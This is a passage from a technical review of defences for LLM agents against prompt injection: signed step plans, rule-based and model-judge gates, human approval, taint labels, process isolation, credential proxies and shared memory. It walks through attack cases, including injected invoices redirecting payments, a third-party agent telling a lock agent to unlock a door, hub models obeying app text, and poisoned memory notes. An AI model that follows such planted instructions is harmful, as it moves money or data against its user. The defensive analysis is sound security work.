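block 3 = "pay the print shop 90"  + end marker
block 2 = "read the invoice"       + hash(block 3)
block 1 = description of the job   + hash(block 2)
head    = hash(block 1) + number of blocks + signature
```

If an attacker changes the payee in block 3, the block's hash no longer matches the one stored in block 2. Changing block 2 to fit would break the match with block 1, and so on up to the signature. At run time, conventional code checks the signature, then releases one step at a time. It carries out a tool call only if the arguments fit the current step, so the agent can't skip or reorder steps.

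The check can be stricter about how some values are written than others. An account number has to match exactly. Invoice items can be in any order, but each must appear the right number of times, since two identical charges are different from one.

Weng and colleagues built 85 attacks in which the agent calls the right payment tool but the attacker tries to change the values, for example by replacing a payment of 85 to the correct payee with one of 500 to another. Without protection, 51.8% of the attacks succeeded against DeepSeek-Chat, 100% against GPT-4o-mini and 9.4% against GPT-5 Reasoning. The low figure for GPT-5 is misleading because the model produced only 12 valid calls, and 8 of them contained the attacker's values. With signed steps, no attack succeeded against any model.

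The setup nearly guarantees that result. The signed steps already contained the correct payee and amount, so the code only had to compare them. This would work well for the firm's monthly rent. But the employee doesn't know the amount of the print shop's invoice until somebody has read it, so she would have to sign a limit instead, and a false amount below the limit would pass.

The team also tried 30 tasks from TheAgentCompany, a benchmark set in a simulated company. With no attack, the agent fully completed 5 tasks without the signed steps and 4 with them, and its average score for partial progress fell from 32.8% to 26.9%. When the team planted malicious files, the agent followed the instructions in them in 6 tasks without the signed steps and in none with them.

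Weng and colleagues exclude open-ended agents, such as research or coding assistants, because nobody can sign steps that aren't known in advance. They also say that an ordinary workflow program is enough when all the inputs are structured. Their design is therefore for jobs with fixed steps that still need a model to interpret unstructured text. Many business processes fit this description, but most requests to a general assistant don't.

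### Rules or a model as the judge?

A gate can apply fixed rules or use another language model to judge whether an action looks safe. Hegelich and colleagues compared the two in tests of ActiveSecHarness, their rule-based gate for coding agents. The judge was qwen3:4b, a 4-billion-parameter model small enough to run on an ordinary computer. It had to answer "block" or "allow" for each of 132 attacks and 120 legitimate actions.

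| Gate | Attacks blocked | Legitimate actions blocked | Median time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple text patterns | 43.9% | 0% | 0.007 ms |
| ActiveSecHarness rules | 93.9% | 0% | 0.03 ms |
| Small model as judge | 100% | 98.3% | 142 ms |

The judge blocked 250 of the 252 actions, including every attack. If it had picked the two to allow at random, it would still have had about a 23% chance of blocking every attack, so this result is very little evidence that it could recognise attacks.

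This is weak evidence about stronger judges, because the model was tiny and was told to give an immediate verdict. Hegelich and colleagues concede that a frontier model would block far fewer legitimate actions, but they didn't test one.

The test also favours the rules. The same team chose the attacks and wrote the rules, and many of the attacks depend on facts that code can measure but a model can only estimate from a description, such as the unpacked size of an archive. The rules originally blocked 93.9% of the 132 attacks. They blocked all of them after the researchers added five rules for the attacks that had got through, but the first figure is more useful because the new rules were tested on the same attacks they were written to stop.

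In the closest test of stronger models, Jing told three recent models to require approval before any dangerous action, then gave each of them 59 disguised attacks. By Jing's count, Claude Opus 5 let through 89.8% of the attacks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 94.9% and GPT-6 Astra 100%.

These figures count "ask" as permission, as they do for the rule-based gate. A model that followed its instructions and asked for approval each time would have scored 100%, the worst possible result. The test shows that these models seldom refused outright, but not how well they would do if they had to choose between allowing and refusing, or if a person were there to answer their requests for approval.

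The models' inconsistency is more telling. When Jing asked about each case five times, all five answers agreed in only 48.7% to 71.3% of cases, depending on the model. An attacker who can try again may eventually get a different answer from a model, whereas a fixed rule always gives the same one. The models also cost an average of $0.22 per decision, although the most expensive cost about 400 times as much as the cheapest.

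Parallax gives some evidence of how a mid-sized judge performs. Claude Haiku 4.5 made all three mistakes that let attacks through under the default settings. In one, it approved a command that lists a program's settings, which often include passwords. Fokou shows the judge only the action, not the conversation, so that text injected into the conversation can't influence it. But the judge then doesn't know what the user wanted, and whether an action is right often depends on that.

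Rules are the better choice when a fact settles the question, such as whether an account number is on the supplier list. A capable model might detect that an email to a customer reveals more than the employee meant to share, which rules can't do. The safest way to combine them is to let the model block actions that the rules allow, but not approve actions that the rules block. An attacker who fools the model can then still do only what the rules allow. This works only if the model seldom blocks legitimate actions. The small model from the ActiveSecHarness test would have blocked so many that the agent would have been nearly useless.

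Either kind of gate can miss an attack if it checks each action separately. In 4 of 12 simulated attacks by Hegelich and colleagues, rules that checked actions this way allowed all five steps. In one of these attacks, an agent copied a secret into a notes file and another agent sent the notes to an approved website. Stopping this requires taint labels or some other record of where the data came from.

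### Asking a person

A person can decide on actions that neither rules nor a model can settle. Jing's system and Parallax both refuse an action if nobody responds. Parallax sends the question to every connected app, waits 300 seconds by default, and accepts the first answer, so the approval is only as secure as the least protected of those apps.

The person needs to see what will actually happen. If the planner writes the question, a hijacked planner can describe a transfer to a thief as the print shop's usual bill. The gate should therefore build the question from the same order that the executor will send. For a payment, it should show the payee, account number and amount, and flag anything unusual, such as an account the firm has never paid before.

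Even the exact text of a command can mislead the user. Hegelich and colleagues describe invisible characters that make a line appear in a different order from the one the computer reads, and commands that hide their contents in an encoded string. Their system removes the invisible characters and decodes the string before it asks the user for approval. The approval should then cover exactly what the user saw, just as it has to cover the exact bytes of a file.

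An attacker could wear users down with a flood of harmless requests before sending the harmful one, so Fokou limits how often the system may ask for approval. Hegelich and colleagues add short lessons that explain blocked attacks to the user. Both measures seem sensible, but neither paper tested whether they work. Fokou simulated the human answers, and only 4 of 12 test cases reached the stage that needed one. Jing calls interactive approval an unmeasured risk.

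Jing's results give an idea of how many questions there might be. On harmless tasks, Claude Opus 5 called for approval 28.0% of the time and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 62.7% of the time. If the office assistant proposed 200 harmless actions a day, its owner would have to answer 56 questions with the first model and about 125 with the second. She could correctly approve every request for months, which is poor practice for noticing the one she should refuse.

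Having a second agent answer the questions would spare her, but it could defeat their purpose. An industry analysis that Jing quotes points out that people can't approve their own requests, but agents can, "by routing through each other." If both agents read the same malicious invoice, the second may be as easy to fool as the first.

A reasonable rule for the office assistant would be to ask for approval only when a payment involves a new payee, a changed account number or an amount above the limit. A small firm might have a few of these a week, and its owner would have time to phone the supplier about each one.

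## How can permissions follow data when the agent plans as it goes?

Most agents choose each step after seeing the result of the last one, so there is no complete plan to check before they start. A policy gate can check each action before it runs, but a payment the employee requested can look identical to one requested in a stranger's email. Information flow control, a technique from the 1970s, lets the gate distinguish them. It attaches a taint label to every piece of data, passes the label on to anything made from that data, and compares it with what each tool requires. CaMeL does this for a program that the model writes in advance, and other systems do it for agents that plan as they go.

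### Labels and the rule for combining them

Costa and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, use labels with two parts in their system, FIDES. The integrity part is "trusted" or "untrusted", depending on whether an outsider could have influenced the data. The confidentiality part lists the people who may read it. When something new comes from two sources, its label is at least as strict as each of theirs:

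```
If z comes from x and y:
  z is trusted only if x and y are both trusted
  z's readers = the people who may read both x and y
```

The usual notation is label(z) = label(x) ⊔ label(y), where ⊔, called a join, gives the least strict label that is at least as strict as both labels.

Each tool has a requirement that the label must meet. For a payment, both the decision to pay and the payment details must be trusted. For an email, every recipient must be allowed to read the contents. Checking recipients alone limits what an attacker can steal, but it doesn't stop prompt injection, since a hijacked assistant could still send nonsense to colleagues.

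Suppose the employee asks the office assistant to pay the print shop's invoice and let the shop know. The model opens the supplier list, which only staff may read, and then the shop's email, which only the shop and the employee may read.

| What the model has read so far | Integrity | Who may read it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The employee's request | Trusted | Anyone |
| The request and the supplier list | Trusted | Staff |
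| The request, the list and the shop's email | Untrusted | The employee |

The model now proposes to pay the shop 90. The payment tool requires a trusted decision, so the gate blocks the payment. The gate also blocks the reply to the shop because it might contain something from the supplier list.

### Why labels spread to everything

In ordinary software, the code shows what each result depends on. If a program adds a price to a postage charge, the total's label comes from those two numbers, and a newsletter elsewhere in memory doesn't affect that label.

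*Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) points out that every token a model reads can influence its output. Measuring each token's influence usually requires access to the model's internals, which most commercial services don't give, so it is safest to assume that everything the model writes depends on everything it has read. An assistant that reads an untrusted newsletter in the morning therefore can't pay the rent in the afternoon unless it starts again with an empty context. This problem is called label creep because labels get stricter with each new input, until almost no useful action is allowed.

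Costa and colleagues measured the effect on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, in runs without attacks. They compared an ordinary agent with added labels and checks to FIDES, which hides untrusted data from the planner. The last column gives the share of tasks in which the agent has to see some data before it can choose its steps.

| Setting | Utility, ordinary agent | Utility, ordinary agent with label checks | Utility, FIDES with label checks | Tasks whose steps depend on data |
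| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Office workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% | 5.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% | 10.0% |
| Bank | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% | 43.8% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% | 42.9% |

Label checks cut the ordinary agent's average over the four settings from 84.3% to 41.9%. Travel is the exception because the policies let many travel tools run after the agent has read untrusted text, as long as no private data leaks.

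### Hiding text to keep the labels clean

FIDES hides only the fields of a tool's result that would make the planner's label stricter. The planner might see when the print shop's email arrived, but it would get variable names in place of the subject and body. As in the Dual LLM pattern, the planner can pass a variable to a tool or have a quarantined model extract something from it. It can also read the variable's contents, but then its context becomes untrusted.

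With the email hidden, the assistant could make this call:

```
pay_invoice(supplier = "print-shop",  # from the request: trusted
            amount   = #AMOUNT)       # from the email: untrusted
```

The decision to pay is now trusted, because the planner hasn't read any untrusted text. A policy that requires every detail to be trusted would still block the call. A more useful policy would require a trusted supplier and accept an untrusted amount up to the firm's limit of 200.

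With the same label checks, FIDES averaged 50.0% utility, compared with 41.9% for the ordinary agent. About half of that gain comes from hiding alone, since a simpler version whose planner can't open variables or query them through a quarantined model averaged 45.9%. The simpler version did slightly better than FIDES in the bank setting. Stronger models may make better use of the ability to open and query variables. With OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model from 2024, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent grew from 8 points to 16.

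Another way to limit label creep is to work out which messages influenced an answer and regenerate it from those alone. The new answer carries only their labels. Costa and colleagues mention this approach but don't use it.

### Three systems compared

Prompt Flow Integrity, from Seoul National University, splits work between a trusted agent and an untrusted one. The trusted agent has all the user's permissions but sees a data ID, such as #DATA0, instead of outside text. The untrusted agent reads the text but has a weaker access token, which might let it search the web or open public files. By default the system trusts no source, but developers and users can list exceptions. In the tests, the exceptions included the BBC, the New York Times and every .gov and .edu website.

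*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents SEAgent, a mandatory access control framework, which means that system-wide rules apply whatever an individual agent decides. SEAgent labels tools, agents and databases instead of each piece of data. A tool's labels describe what it acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive the action is, whether its output is personal, and whether that output could contain an attack. As the agents work, SEAgent records calls and their results in a graph. Before each tool call, it checks the graph for paths that match a rule. One rule blocks any path from a tool that returns unfiltered outside text to a tool that changes something of moderate or high sensitivity.

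| | Prompt Flow Integrity | FIDES | SEAgent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labels | Trusted or untrusted, and the source | Trusted or untrusted, and the permitted readers | Five per tool, fewer per agent or database |
| What the planner sees of outside text | A data ID | A variable name, unless it opens the variable | The full text |
| What the code checks | Privileged tool calls, final answers and text about to become instructions | Tool calls | Tool calls and the path that led to them |
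| If a check fails | The user decides | The call fails, and the planner can try another way | The call fails or the user decides, depending on the rule |
| Successful attacks on AgentDojo, without and with the system | 81.4% and 0% of tasks | 152 and 0 attacks | 39.1% and 0% of attacks |
| Utility, without and with the system | 81.4% and 61.9% on AgentDojo | 84.3% and 50.0% on AgentDojo | 73.0% and 68.3% on API-Bank |

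The figures for Prompt Flow Integrity and FIDES are for GPT-4o. All the results come from the systems' own developers, and the three zeros don't mean the same thing.

Kim and colleagues count an attack as blocked whenever the user gets a warning, because she might refuse. But they apparently calculate utility as if she approves every legitimate request, so the two figures would hold together only for a user who can always tell attacks from legitimate requests. The researchers also changed 10 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks and wrote 97 new attacks that use false data. With three other models from 2024, no attack succeeded either, and utility ranged from 47.4% to 65.0%. The model caused about three quarters of the 108 failures on tasks that the ordinary agent had completed, by misusing a data ID or writing a poor query for the untrusted agent. On AgentDojo, the system used 91% more tokens than the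 ordinary agent and took 63% longer.

AgentDojo's scoring counted three attacks on FIDES as successful, all in the Slack setting. Costa and colleagues reviewed them by hand and counted none. They discounted such cases if, for example, the policy had stopped the attempt or it allowed the action, such as sending a Slack message with no link and nothing confidential in it.

A bigger concern is how they chose the labels. They marked a field as untrusted if any of AgentDojo's attacks uses it. Under this rule, even a colleague's email counted as untrusted, but the amounts of bank transactions counted as trusted because no attack in the benchmark uses them, even though anyone who sends a payment chooses its amount. In one task, the user asks the agent to change his password if it finds a suspicious transaction. GPT-4o saw a large amount and changed the password without reading the transaction's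 description. The system allowed this because the amount was labeled trusted.

SEAgent seems to lose the least utility, but Ji and colleagues measured that on API-Bank, a benchmark of everyday tool use, by counting the tool calls that matched the reference answers. On tasks that need two tools, the score fell from 74.4% to 50.0%, a larger drop than the average. The rules would probably hinder the office assistant much more. Ji and colleagues' labelling guide gives sending an email as an example of moderate sensitivity, and an inbox is full of unfiltered outside text. Taken literally, the rule about outside text would stop the assistant from replying to any email from outside the firm, let alone paying an invoice.

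SEAgent's labels can also be wrong. OpenAI's o1 proposed them, and human reviewers corrected its mistakes. For example, o1 rated a tool that opens web pages as low sensitivity, but the reviewers rated it moderate because it could lead to a phishing site. With the lower rating, the rule against acting on outside text would never apply to that tool. SEAgent also allows any action that no rule covers, so a missing rule can let a harmful action through, just as a wrong label can.

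### When one agent asks another to act

Ji and colleagues demonstrate an attack on a home system in which several agents share a message channel. The user installs a third-party web search agent. It has no access to the door lock, but its hidden instructions tell it to ask the smart lock agent, before every search, to unlock the front door. The lock agent then opens the door. This is the confused deputy problem again, and checking the lock agent's permissions wouldn't help, because it is allowed to unlock doors.

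SEAgent looks at where the request came from:

1. The user asks the search agent to find something. The graph now has an arrow from the user to the search agent.
2. The search agent sends its message, which adds an arrow to the lock agent.
3. The lock agent tries to call the unlocking tool. Before the tool runs, SEAgent examines the path from the search agent through the lock agent to the tool.
4. The search agent's label is "unfiltered", because nobody has verified it, and the tool's sensitivity is high. This matches the following rule, so SEAgent blocks the call and warns the user.

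```
deny   unfiltered agent -> * -> tool
if     the tool's sensitivity is not LOW
```

The same approach would help if the office assistant consisted of a mail agent and a payment agent. A payment request from the mail agent would still have a path back to the stranger's email, even if the mail agent had reworded it.

The only evidence for this part of SEAgent is a worked example, because Ji and colleagues found no large benchmark for such attacks. They ran a benchmark with up to nine cooperating agents, but it measured only speed and usefulness, with no labels or rules in force. The rule matching may also have a gap. In the published algorithm, a rule matches only paths with the same number of points as its pattern. This suggests that the star stands for exactly one agent. If so, an attacker could escape the rule by passing the request through two agents. The released code may handle longer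 chains, but this is worth testing.

SEAgent also clears the graph and the agents' contexts after each round, so that an earlier web search doesn't block an unrelated task. A separate model selects the earlier messages that a new request needs, and code restores their connections in the graph. An attacker's text can therefore return in a later round, but the graph still records where it came from.

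### Do strict labels block too much honest work?

A system that halves an agent's utility is hard to recommend, even if it stops every attack. But some of the lost tasks are ones the system should block. Many of FIDES's failures in the bank setting were tasks in which the user tells the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which would let an attacker who can edit the file direct the agent.

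Other losses are avoidable. In one Slack task, the planner fetched the list of channels even though the user had already named the right one. Channel names can come from outsiders, so the unnecessary fetch made the context untrusted. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, blame such mistakes on planners that aren't told the rules. Their agent, Prudentia, is built on FIDES and shares several of its developers. Prudentia tells the planner which labels its data carry and what each tool requires. Before opening a variable, the planner has to explain why it needs to and list the calls it intends to make afterwards.

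Kolluri and colleagues also argue that the usual comparison is unfair because it sets a labelled agent that may never ask for help against an undefended one that may do anything. GitHub's Copilot Chat, like many products, prompts the user before any tool call that does more than read. For such products, what matters is how many interruptions the labels prevent. The researchers therefore measure the share of tasks that an agent completes with at most *k* human decisions. Other papers report utility for labelled agents at *k* = 0 and for undefended agents with, in effect, no limit on *k*.

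On AgentDojo, just adding labels to an ordinary agent reduced the number of human decisions by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing the number of tasks completed. Compared with FIDES, Prudentia reduced the number of human decisions by a factor of up to 1.9 and completed up to 9% more tasks with no human help. On WASP, another benchmark, Prudentia needed no human decisions, but WASP contains only tasks whose steps don't depend on the data. Human decisions were counted only for tasks that the agent completed, and the count is based on the assumption that a person would have approved every action in them.

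Whether this answers the objection depends on how the firm handles approvals now. If the employee already approves every payment by hand, labels reduce her work. Prompt Flow Integrity asked the user 144 questions over AgentDojo's 97 tasks, compared with 399 for an agent that asked before every tool call. If the assistant runs unattended, such questions add work, and a system that can't ask anyone will fail at some of the tasks.

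Kim and colleagues report no false alarms, but they count an alert as correct whenever untrusted data reaches a privileged action. A warning about the print shop's genuine invoice would count as correct even though it would annoy the employee. The system even warns her when its final answer contains outside text, unless she has marked the source as trusted.

### Who may release labelled data?

All these systems need a way to make exceptions, since otherwise labels would only get stricter. Declassification is the deliberate release of data to people whom its label excludes. Endorsement is the equivalent for integrity, and means marking untrusted data as trusted. Anyone who can declassify or endorse data can undo the protection, so it matters who can do so and what they check.

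The narrowest exception is a person's approval of one action, such as a single payment. The user can also endorse the data itself. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email with ten things to do. Approving each action would take ten decisions, while endorsing the email takes only one. Endorsement is riskier because it covers everything in the text, including any entry an attacker has added. The user has to read all of it, and she needs to see the same text as the model. Prompt Flow Integrity shows her the raw text and its source before it lets the trusted agent follow instructions in it, so she could see text hidden as white type on a white background if she read that far.

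Prudentia doesn't let users declassify private data in the same general way. Kolluri and colleagues left this out because whether to share a secret usually depends on the situation, so they prefer to have the user approve each message. A similar argument could apply to endorsement, since an employee might be happy for the agent to use a colleague's list to add meetings to her calendar but not to move money.

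A developer can set exceptions in advance, such as a FIDES policy that allows an untrusted yes or no but blocks untrusted text. Code can check the data's type without asking anyone, although the planner that Costa and colleagues tested didn't include this feature. A developer can also declare a whole source trustworthy, which is easy to do carelessly. SEAgent's only two false alarms on API-Bank occurred when an agent consulted Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest preventing such alarms by labelling Wikipedia as trusted, even though anyone can edit it.

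Under one of FIDES's policies, the planner can send private data to people outside the list of readers without asking, as long as no untrusted text has influenced the decision. The rationale is that the user must have wanted the data sent. This rule, called robust declassification, keeps attackers from triggering a leak, but it doesn't check whether the model understood the request. If the employee asks the assistant to send the print shop its order and the model attaches the payroll by mistake, the labels won't prevent the leak.

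Exceptions can also outlast the task, because both Prompt Flow Integrity and SEAgent let the user make a choice permanent. In Prompt Flow Integrity, she can trust a source from then on, and for email the source is the sender's address. Her trust in the print shop therefore wouldn't extend to strangers, though it would help anyone who broke into the shop's mailbox. SEAgent writes a new rule for the path she allowed, which specifies tools and agents but not senders. If she permanently allowed the path from the inbox to the payment tool after one genuine invoice, an invoice from anybody could then take the same path. For payments, it would be safer to offer her only the one-time option.

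## How should tools, memory and credentials be divided among compartments?

Taint labels can keep a stranger's email from triggering a payment, but an assistant that uses them may still have one process, one memory and one set of credentials. Horizontal separation divides all three among compartments, so an attacker who takes over the compartment that reads mail finds no bank credentials there. The obvious approach is to give each application its own compartment, as phones do.

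### One compartment per app

*IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) takes this approach with assistants that run third-party apps. In most such assistants, one model reads the descriptions and outputs of all the apps together, so any app can influence the others. IsolateGPT runs each app in a "spoke", a separate process with its own model session and memory. Spokes can communicate with each other only through a hub, which also receives the user's requests and picks the apps. In the design, ordinary code passes the messages at both ends.

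Suppose the user asks for an email to a colleague with a report from her cloud drive attached.

1. The hub's planning model reads the request and the app descriptions. It picks the email app and notes that the drive app may need to help.
2. The hub starts the email spoke and, with the user's permission, gives it the request and the data it needs.
3. The email spoke's model works out that it needs a file, and the spoke asks the hub for an app that can fetch one.
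4. The hub sends back the format for such a request, the format of the answer and a temporary ID. It doesn't name the drive app.
5. The email spoke fills in the request. The hub asks the user for permission and passes the request to the drive spoke, whose answer returns the same way.
6. The email spoke asks the user to confirm before it sends the email, because nobody can undo that.

The code drops any message that doesn't fit the format. Wu and colleagues suggest that it could also approve dates, integers and URLs without asking the user, while free text would need her approval. URLs seem a poor choice, since one URL can hold a paragraph of stolen text. When the user has to decide, the hub warns her if the request wasn't part of its plan. She can give permission once, for the session or permanently, but she can't permanently approve an irreversible action.

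Using GPT-4, the researchers tested 1,598 attacks in which an app tries to control another app or steal data. Of these, 20.2% succeeded against the same assistant without isolation. With IsolateGPT, 7.6% reached a permission request, and all of those requests carried a warning. The attack success rate is therefore between zero and 7.6%, depending on how the user answers. The benchmark contains only attacks, so it doesn't measure how often the warning also appears on legitimate requests.

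Isolation also helped when nobody was attacking. In one example, a user told a health app about her heart surgery and later booked a flight. When the travel app made a vague request for personal information, the undivided assistant sent it her medical history, while IsolateGPT asked for her permission first.

Wu and colleagues don't try to stop attacks that stay inside one app. A malicious email can still take over the email spoke, which can both read and send mail. The office assistant would have the same weakness if its developer put the whole mailbox in one compartment, so separating reading from sending is safer, even though one app provides both.

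The time that IsolateGPT adds depends on how many apps a request needs.

| Type of request | Requests tested | Average time, no isolation | Average time, IsolateGPT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No app | 42 | 19.5 s | 21.4 s |
| One app | 20 | 32.0 s | 39.2 s |
| Several apps | 20 | 30.3 s | 65.3 s |
| Several apps that work together | 21 | 24.7 s | 49.3 s |

Wu and colleagues emphasise that IsolateGPT added less than 30% to the time taken for three quarters of the requests. But 42 of the 103 requests used no app, and the time roughly doubled for those that used several. The test approved all permission requests automatically, so these figures exclude the time a real user would take to decide. In a sample of the requests, IsolateGPT cost 1.85 times as much as the undivided assistant. It gave as many correct final answers in all the tests with apps.

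Reviewers for NDSS, a security conference, reproduced results from the released code. Their instructions covered four worked examples and one of the speed benchmarks, but not the 1,598 attacks.

### Attacks through the hub, and a design without that weakness

In another worked example, a user compared fares from two ride apps, and the malicious one, Quick Ride, tried to add $10 to the fare of its competitor, Metro Hail. IsolateGPT prevented this. Li, Mallick and colleagues later made a similar attack work on IsolateGPT's public code (*ACE*, NDSS 2026). Quick Ride's answer contained an instruction to report a higher fare for Metro Hail, and a model in the hub read the answer and followed the instruction.

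They found two more attacks. In the first, Quick Ride's answer included a claim that criminals were using all fare apps to distribute drugs, and the hub's model stopped before querying Metro Hail. In the second, Quick Ride's description included an instruction for the planning model to leave Metro Hail out. The second attack violates Wu and colleagues' assumption that an app store would check descriptions, but it doesn't contradict their claims.

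None of the three attacks broke the isolation between processes, but that isolation did not help because one model read text from every compartment and acted on it. A planted instruction can similarly pass between agents that each run CaMeL.

Li and colleagues' own system, ACE, keeps all app text away from the planner:

1. A model that sees only the user's request, and optionally some trusted background, invents the apps it would like to have, such as a fare calculator. It then writes a short program that uses them.
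2. Another model matches the invented apps with installed ones. It judges each pair separately, so one app's description can't exclude a competitor.
3. Ordinary code checks the finished program against rules about which data may reach which app.
4. Each app runs in its own container with only the permissions it needs. A trusted program carries data between the containers and checks its type.

When Quick Ride sent its instruction to ACE, the user saw Metro Hail's real fare and a type error for Quick Ride. A false number would have passed the type check, but Quick Ride could have misstated only its own fare.

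ACE never called the attacker's app on a benchmark of 1,054 injection attacks. On another benchmark, it called the app in 3 of 2,000 trials. The researchers say it did so each time because the app suited the task. No outside team seems to have repeated these tests.

ACE's stricter planning probably reduces its utility somewhat. With GPT-4.1, ACE completed 80% of tasks with 26 tools and 85.7% of tasks that query a database. IsolateGPT scored 100% and 95% on the same two sets with an older version of GPT-4. Li and colleagues report that ACE is much faster, but that comparison also uses two different models, so it is weak evidence about the designs. Matching can be expensive because the number of pairs grows with the number of installed apps. With GPT-4.1, a request cost about $0.01 with one tool and $0.27 with 26. So far, ACE handles only single requests, without follow-up questions.

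### What enforces each boundary

IsolateGPT and ACE both rely on the operating system to isolate apps from each other. Many developers instead write one program with several prompts and call each prompt an agent.

Suppose the office assistant runs as a single process, with one prompt for a mail agent and another for a payment agent. The process holds both the mail password and the bank token. It belongs to one user, and the operating system gives everything in it the same permissions. **The operating system therefore does not isolate two prompts that share a process and a set of credentials.** Only the developer's code keeps the mail agent from using the payment tool.

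That can be enough if the mail agent can only return text, like the quarantined model in the Dual LLM pattern, but not if it can run commands. A command normally inherits the permissions of the program that starts it, so it may be able to read the bank token and make payments without the payment tool. Kim and colleagues report in their survey that many frameworks guide developers to store such keys unencrypted in environment variables, which a program's commands usually inherit.

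| Boundary | What enforces it | What it stops | What it doesn't stop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate model context | The controlling code | Text in one context directly influencing the model in another | Code that reads the other agent's files or credentials |
| Restricted process | The operating system | Access to other processes' memory and to forbidden files or system calls | Misuse of whatever the process may still reach |
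| Container | The operating system, which all containers share | Access to files and programs outside the container | Attacks on the shared operating system, misuse of folders that the developer shares with the container |
| Virtual machine | The software that runs the virtual machines | Most attacks on the host, even from a compromised guest system | Misuse of credentials and network access inside the machine |
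| Network rules | A firewall or proxy outside the compartment | Connections to addresses that aren't approved | Leaks through an approved site |
| Scoped token | The service that accepts the token, such as a bank | Actions outside the token's scope | Harmful actions within the scope |

IsolateGPT limits which system calls each process can make, caps each process's memory and processor time, and lets each app contact only its own internet domain.

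File and network limits depend on each other. Anthropic explains that an agent with free network access could send out the user's login keys, while one with free file access could escape the sandbox and gain network access. A compartment must also be unable to change its own settings. In an early version of AutoGPT, an open-source agent, an attacker could get the model to overwrite the file that configured its own container.

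A container also does not protect secrets that the developer puts inside it. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* warns that code written by an agent can use the files, credentials and network of its environment. It recommends isolated machines, separate environments for users or jobs that must not share data, and outgoing connections only to approved addresses.

### Letting an agent use a secret without seeing it

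OpenSSH's monitor signs messages for the child process but never gives it the private key. A credential proxy does something similar for an agent. It runs outside the agent's compartment and holds the real secret, while the agent has only a placeholder:

```
The agent writes:   POST https://bank.example/payments
                    Authorization: {BANK_TOKEN}
                    supplier=print-shop  amount=90

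The proxy checks:   Does this address belong to the bank?
                    May this compartment make payments?

The proxy sends:    the same request, with the real token
```

An injection can't make the model reveal a token it has never seen. But a hijacked agent can still send requests through the proxy, which becomes a confused deputy if it attaches the token to every request. The proxy should therefore apply rules similar to a policy gate's. A proxy like this could have prevented the PocketOS deletion by attaching the token only to requests that add or remove domain names, even though the token allowed more.

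The agents in Kim and colleagues' survey use simpler versions. Browser Use, a web agent, replaces secrets with placeholders before text reaches the model's provider. The user lists which sites may receive which secret. Skyvern, another web agent, uses placeholders for one-time login codes and restores the real code only in the login form. It recognises the codes by their text pattern, so it can miss a code in an unusual format.

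Many services email login codes and password-reset links, which complicates the division of the office assistant. If the bank does this, a hijacked mail compartment could request a code or link, read it and perhaps log in to the bank, even though it holds no bank credential. A developer can reduce this risk by having the bank send its codes elsewhere, or by having conventional software remove such messages before the mail compartment reads the inbox. Letting the compartment connect only to the mail server would help too.

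Each compartment should also have its own identity. If the whole assistant logs in as the employee, the bank can't tell whether a request came from the payment compartment or the mail compartment. If each has a separate identity, the bank can refuse all requests from the mail compartment. Kim and colleagues distinguish identities for a user, an agent and a single task. A token for a single task can expire when the task ends, so a thief who copies it has little time to use it.

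### Memory as a channel between sessions

Memory can undo the separation of tools. If all parts of the office assistant share one memory, a record written in one compartment can influence another weeks later.

1. In March, a stranger writes that the print shop has a new bank account. The mail compartment saves a note about it.
2. In April, the employee asks the assistant to pay the print shop. The payment compartment searches the memory for the shop and finds the note.
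3. It takes the note for the firm's own knowledge and pays the new account.

Nothing in the April session comes directly from an outsider, so a filter that checks only new emails and web pages finds nothing. The assistant's developer may have limited the messages between the two compartments to a few numbers, but the compartments can still exchange any text through the shared memory.

In memory poisoning, an attacker plants false records in an agent's memory. Kim and colleagues explain that agents often retrieve records by similarity of meaning, so attackers write false records that closely resemble the requests they expect. Researchers almost always choose by hand where to inject the record, so their tests probably show more about what a poisoned record can do than about how easily an outsider can plant one. Memory poisoning does happen in real products, though. *Systems Security Foundations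 for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) includes among its 11 real attacks one on ChatGPT's Mac app, in which planted memories leaked later conversations.

A developer has to decide which compartments may write and read each kind of record. In IsolateGPT, each spoke keeps a memory of its own conversations and can get other data only through the hub and with the user's consent. But the hub logs the messages between the user and all the apps, and a model summarises this log for later planning. If the summary retains an instruction from an app's answer, the planning model could read it in a later session.

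For the office assistant, these rules would prevent the April payment:

- Only the employee can change the suppliers' account numbers, and she does so in ordinary software outside the agent.
- The mail compartment can save notes, but only it can read them.
- The assistant saves a preference, such as which invoices to pay first, only from what the employee typed herself.

Some notes will have to cross between compartments, for instance when the employee wants a summary of the month's correspondence and payments. Each note, and any summary of it, should keep the note's taint label permanently. If the label is lost when the assistant saves the note, the system will treat a stranger's claim as trusted data. Recording the source of each note also helps after an attack, because the firm can find and delete everything that came from the same email.

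### What existing agents do

In a March 2026 survey, Kim and colleagues examined six open-source agents: three that write software (Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenHands) and three that operate websites (Browser Use, Nanobrowser and Skyvern). Only OpenHands and Nanobrowser had some privilege separation, and none of the six tracked information flow.

OpenHands gives its coding agent tools to access files and its browsing agent tools to access the network. But it doesn't sandbox each command and recommends running the entire agent in a container, so the boundary between its agents seems to depend on OpenHands' own code. Nanobrowser gives its planner and navigator different permissions, and a hijacked navigator can't directly change the plan.

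The count of two in six may be slightly too low. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, already ran shell commands in a sandbox without network access. The survey counts this as access control, but the sandbox is also a compartment in the ordinary sense, since commands inside it have fewer permissions than Codex itself.

According to their 2026 documentation, Codex and Claude Code both offer such a sandbox, but with different defaults. Codex on a user's own computer starts with the sandbox on and network access off (OpenAI, *Agent approvals & security*). In Claude Code, the user has to turn the sandbox on (Anthropic, *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*). The operating system then enforces the limits on every shell command and any program the command starts.

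| | Codex on the user's computer | Claude Code |
| --- | --- | --- |
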